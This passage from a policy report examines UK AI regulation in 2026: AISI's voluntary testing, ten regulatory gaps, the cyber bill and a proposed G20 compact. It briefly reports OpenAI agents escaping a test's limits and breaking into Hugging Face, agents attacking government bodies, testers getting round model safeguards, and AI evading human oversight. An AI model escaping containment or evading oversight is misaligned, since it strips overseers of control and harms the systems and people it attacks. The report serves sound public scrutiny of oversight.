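At present, her first difficulty is finding out that software was involved. Data protection law requires organisations to be open about their use of personal data, but Malcolm told the committee that practice varied. If she does find out, she can complain to the ICO, which can investigate whether the employer explained its use of her data and had proper safeguards for automated decisions. The ICO is also preparing a code on these decisions.

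The EHRC handles age discrimination. It can demand evidence and examine the data behind a system, but its budget is frozen, so it has to choose its cases carefully. The person affected could also bring their own claim against the employer under the Equality Act. The EHRC recently supported an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. Stephenson said he could not have afforded the case without that help.

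Holmes's bill would help her in some ways. The employer would have an AI officer responsible for preventing discrimination, and an accredited auditor could examine the software. The Authority could notice that the ICO and the EHRC were both dealing with the same product and encourage them to act together. But she still might not learn that software had rejected her. Holmes told peers that anyone subject to a service involving AI would see a label. However, the bill requires suppliers to inform "customers", and the software company's customer is the employer.

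The bill also does not give the Authority the power to hear her complaint, reopen the decision or order compensation. In 2024 Holmes asked where someone rejected in this way should go. Under his bill, she would still have to go to the ICO, the EHRC or a court.

The committee's proposals would give the applicant more protection. If the software counted as having a significant effect on applicants, the employer would have to tell her about it and explain what it was for. She could take her concern to a single body with the power to punish wrongdoing, and the company that made the software would share responsibility for preventing discrimination. If the law classed recruitment software as high risk, as the EU's AI Act does, the employer might also need approval before using it.

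## The dispute over a regulator for the most powerful models

Labour's June 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By early December 2026 there was still no such law.

### What happened to the promise

The King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the new government's legislative plans, was already more cautious than the manifesto. Ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but the accompanying list of bills included no AI bill.

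In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate within the next year. He planned to make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to put AISI at arm's length from ministers. The government intended to consult the public first, but repeatedly delayed the consultation. The press reported in 2025 that ministers did not want to diverge from the Trump administration, and Kyle came to favour a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Work on compulsory pre-release testing lapsed, and the King's Speech of May 2026 did not mention a law on frontier models.

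That month an MP asked whether voluntary commitments through AISI were still enough. The minister replied that rules already applied at the point of use and that the government had taken new powers over chatbots, according to Westminster Brief. The minister did not address the models behind these products, which were the subject of the question. In the Lords debate of 4 June, a peer said the government was legislating across sectors on cyber security but hesitating to do so on AI safety, according to Parallel Parliament.

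The pressure grew over the summer. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described reports of other agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. By 12 October, Narayan was promising that "we will legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He also told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but no British law gave him the power to enforce this.

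### What AISI can and cannot do

AISI tries to find out what a new model can do and how easily someone could misuse it. For example, its staff might test whether a model can help with a cyber attack, and then try to get past its safeguards. If they have access before release, the developer has time to fix what they find. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said that AISI had more than 100 technical specialists.

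By the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, and some developers had changed their safeguards as a result. Anthropic, for instance, said in September 2025 that it had restructured part of its safeguards after British and American government testers found ways round them. AISI also publishes findings and has written guidance with the National Cyber Security Centre on preparing for attacks that use frontier AI.

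All this testing depends on the developers' consent. In 2024 the Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to test some models before release, although companies had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley summit. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the MPs wanted the next government to name any company that had refused.

The problem came back in 2026. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In his October statement, Narayan said ministers had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to models before release. The talks included a gathering of developers that the King hosted in Scotland.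 Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models and named Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but no model from Anthropic.

AISI also cannot require a company to report an incident. After the Hugging Face attack, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September. She asked what reporting requirements existed, whether he thought them adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

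AISI's limits were clearest in June 2026, when peers discussed Fable 5 and Mythos, two Anthropic models it had tested before their release. According to Hansard, a peer said on 16 June that AISI had found ways round the safeguards, some of which could expose dangerous information, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches.

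The minister did not dispute this account. She said that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre had advised companies and regulators on how to protect themselves, and she repeated the government's usual argument for sector regulators. Such advice is useful after a model is released, but a hospital regulator could not have kept either model off the market.

The case for a veto is more complicated than the exchange suggests. Neither the peer nor the minister said how serious the remaining weaknesses were, or whether Anthropic had fixed any before launch. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested, though some took much longer than others. If any such finding were enough to block a release, a regulator would have had to block every system AISI had tested. Parliament would therefore need to decide how much risk is acceptable,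 or delegate that decision.

### Ten gaps

This is the first of ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified on 18 November 2026 in *Guardrails for growth*. The committee said that Britain lacks:

- definitions of acceptable harm, and thresholds for risk;
- legal powers to get access to models;
- independent checks on developers' safety claims;
- adequate controls on training, containment and a company's own use of a model before release;
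- a requirement to produce evidence of safety before release;
- compulsory reporting of incidents;
- powers to restrict or halt deployment;
- adequate safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
- adequate rules on liability and redress;
- adequate protection for whistleblowers.

The fourth gap matters because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a regulator that examined models only when they were ready for release could have missed the danger. The eighth gap mainly concerns open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

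A frontier regulator would not need to deal with all ten. Courts could handle compensation, for example, and employment law could protect whistleblowers. The committee thinks no single approach is enough. Besides targeted regulation, it suggests a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

### Should the tester also enforce?

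Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer and engineer, proposes the most modest remedy, which is to make AISI an independent statutory adviser. Ministers can currently reorganise or close AISI without asking Parliament. A statute could protect it from this and let it publish unwelcome advice. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, would go further and make AISI the regulator. The business committee's report points towards a third option, a separate frontier regulator able to pause training or block a release.

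If AISI were a statutory adviser and found a serious weakness in a model a week before its launch, it could recommend a delay and perhaps publish its reasons. The developer could still release the model, though ministers would find it harder to say they had not been warned. If AISI were the regulator, it could order the delay. If the regulator were a separate body, AISI would give it the findings and the regulator would decide.

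Giving AISI the power would be quicker and would keep scarce expertise in one place. A new regulator would have to compete with AISI, and with companies that pay far more, for the small group of people who can test frontier models. If it relied on AISI's tests instead, a disagreement between the two bodies could delay an urgent decision.

But AISI might learn less if it could punish developers. They now show its staff unfinished models and discuss weaknesses, partly because nothing they reveal can lead to a fine. If AISI became a regulator, they might send lawyers to those meetings and hand over only what the law required. Aviation deals with a similar problem by giving the two jobs to separate bodies. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why a crash happened without assigning blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority enforces the rules.

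Making AISI the regulator would also create a conflict of interest, because AISI helps developers improve their safeguards and would then have to judge safeguards it had helped design.

These are reasons to separate the two jobs, but they do not justify leaving access voluntary. Parliament could give AISI the right to test models and receive incident reports, and give someone else the power to stop a release. Developers could then not refuse a test, and AISI's researchers would not have to decide on penalties. The committee's position fits this arrangement fairly well. It wants to protect the cooperation AISI has relied on, but says that cooperation does not guarantee access, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company disagrees with the government about safety. It also says that a government accountable to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable, so it would not leave that decision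 to scientists alone.

### The cyber bill

The government has taken a narrower step through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill tightens the security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and IT contractors, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October Narayan said he was considering how the bill could also deal with AI, including "loss of control", where a system evades human oversight. He mentioned near-miss reporting as one possibility.

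An amendment followed on 19 October, but accounts of its scope conflict. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The government would later consult industry and introduce secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act.

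Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gave the bill a much broader reading, in which ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and impose sanctions on those that refused. A developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier to an essential service, for example if an energy company used its model.

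Both accounts may be right, since ministers can take a wide power for a limited purpose and decide later how much of it to use. If Smith's reading is correct, the clause would fill part of the gap in access to models and perhaps some of the gap in incident reporting, but it would still fall well short of a frontier regulator. Its purpose is to protect essential services from cyber risks, so it would not obviously cover a model that made it easier to build a biological weapon. Ministers would also hold the powers themselves, rather than an independent body. Prime Minister Burnham has acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI, according to Business Quarter.

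Smith also objected that the government had added the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which in her view left a single day for proper scrutiny. Supporters of a frontier law have reason to share this complaint, because ministers would have little guidance on when to use a power that Parliament has barely discussed. The bill was still not law on 30 November.

### Developers abroad

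The main objection to a British frontier regulator is that it would have few developers in Britain to regulate. The business committee accepts that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside the UK's jurisdiction. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American.

The Online Safety Act and British data protection law both apply to foreign companies with British users. A frontier regulator could likewise require foreign companies to provide evidence of safety before offering a model to British customers, and fine those that did not comply.

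Controlling what a company does abroad is much harder. Breese describes a copyright case in which the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes image-generating software. Getty dropped its claim about the software's training after accepting that there was no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. Parliament could write a frontier law that covered training abroad, but an order to pause training in California would still be difficult to enforce without American help.

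Open-weight models are even harder to control, because a British ban on a release would not remove the files from the internet, and Chinese developers are producing more and more of these models. Keeping a dangerous model off the British market also would not stop someone overseas from using it to attack a British hospital. The power to block a British release is therefore more useful against the misuse of commercial products in Britain than against the worst risks that worry supporters of a regulator.

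Even where the law can reach developers, using it may lead them to delay or withhold models in Britain. Smith argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, including for finding and fixing weaknesses in software, and needs them without delay. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

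These figures do not suggest that stricter rules would make most models unavailable. Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain its 7%. The EU regulates AI much more extensively, and its figure is only four percentage points higher, although other differences between the two markets may have affected the comparison. Stricter rules could well cause some delay, and a short delay to the best model could matter more than a long delay to ten minor ones. A rule that let a regulator block releases might have a larger effect than anything in these data.

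The Fable and Mythos affair is better evidence for the objection. According to the peer who raised it, President Trump gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make the models unavailable to non-US citizens. The minister told the Lords that the models had become unavailable worldwide. The US government could do this because Anthropic is an American company. British scientists had tested the models before release, but British ministers could only say that they were in touch with the US government.

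### Burnham's four principles

Burnham's answer to this problem is an international agreement. In September he said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to arrange one, and he presented the country as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

Burnham set out the plan on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees. The day before, he had received *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). He read out two passages, recorded in the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). In the first, AISI said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. In the second, it said it believed, while remaining "highly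 uncertain", that AI could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. The letter also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham proposed four principles:

- Control. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
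- Transparency. Developers should be open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents rapidly.
- Independent verification. Outside experts, possibly working inside the companies, should check how developers manage the risks.
- AI for good. Developers should maximise the benefits of AI and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told him that the principles echoed many of those in the committee's report. The second and third match gaps on the committee's list. The first calls for the ability to intervene, without specifying whether a regulator, a minister or the company itself would use it.

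Byrne also asked whether the companies would accept the principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that he had spoken to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry were worried and wanted governments to intervene, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). This is encouraging for the talks, but a company that wants intervention in general can still resist a particular inspection.

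The government wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) said that AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, the plan has to overcome American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable.

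A compact would make it harder for developers to play countries off against each other, and could bring in the governments that have real power over the largest companies. But each country would still need someone to check that developers complied. The business committee wants Britain to work on domestic law and an international convention at the same time. Business Quarter reported that Burnham, asked about an AI bill on 30 November, indicated that common principles should come before further national law. He accepted that governments might have to begin introducing safeguards before the 2027 summit, but the government has set no timetable for a bill.
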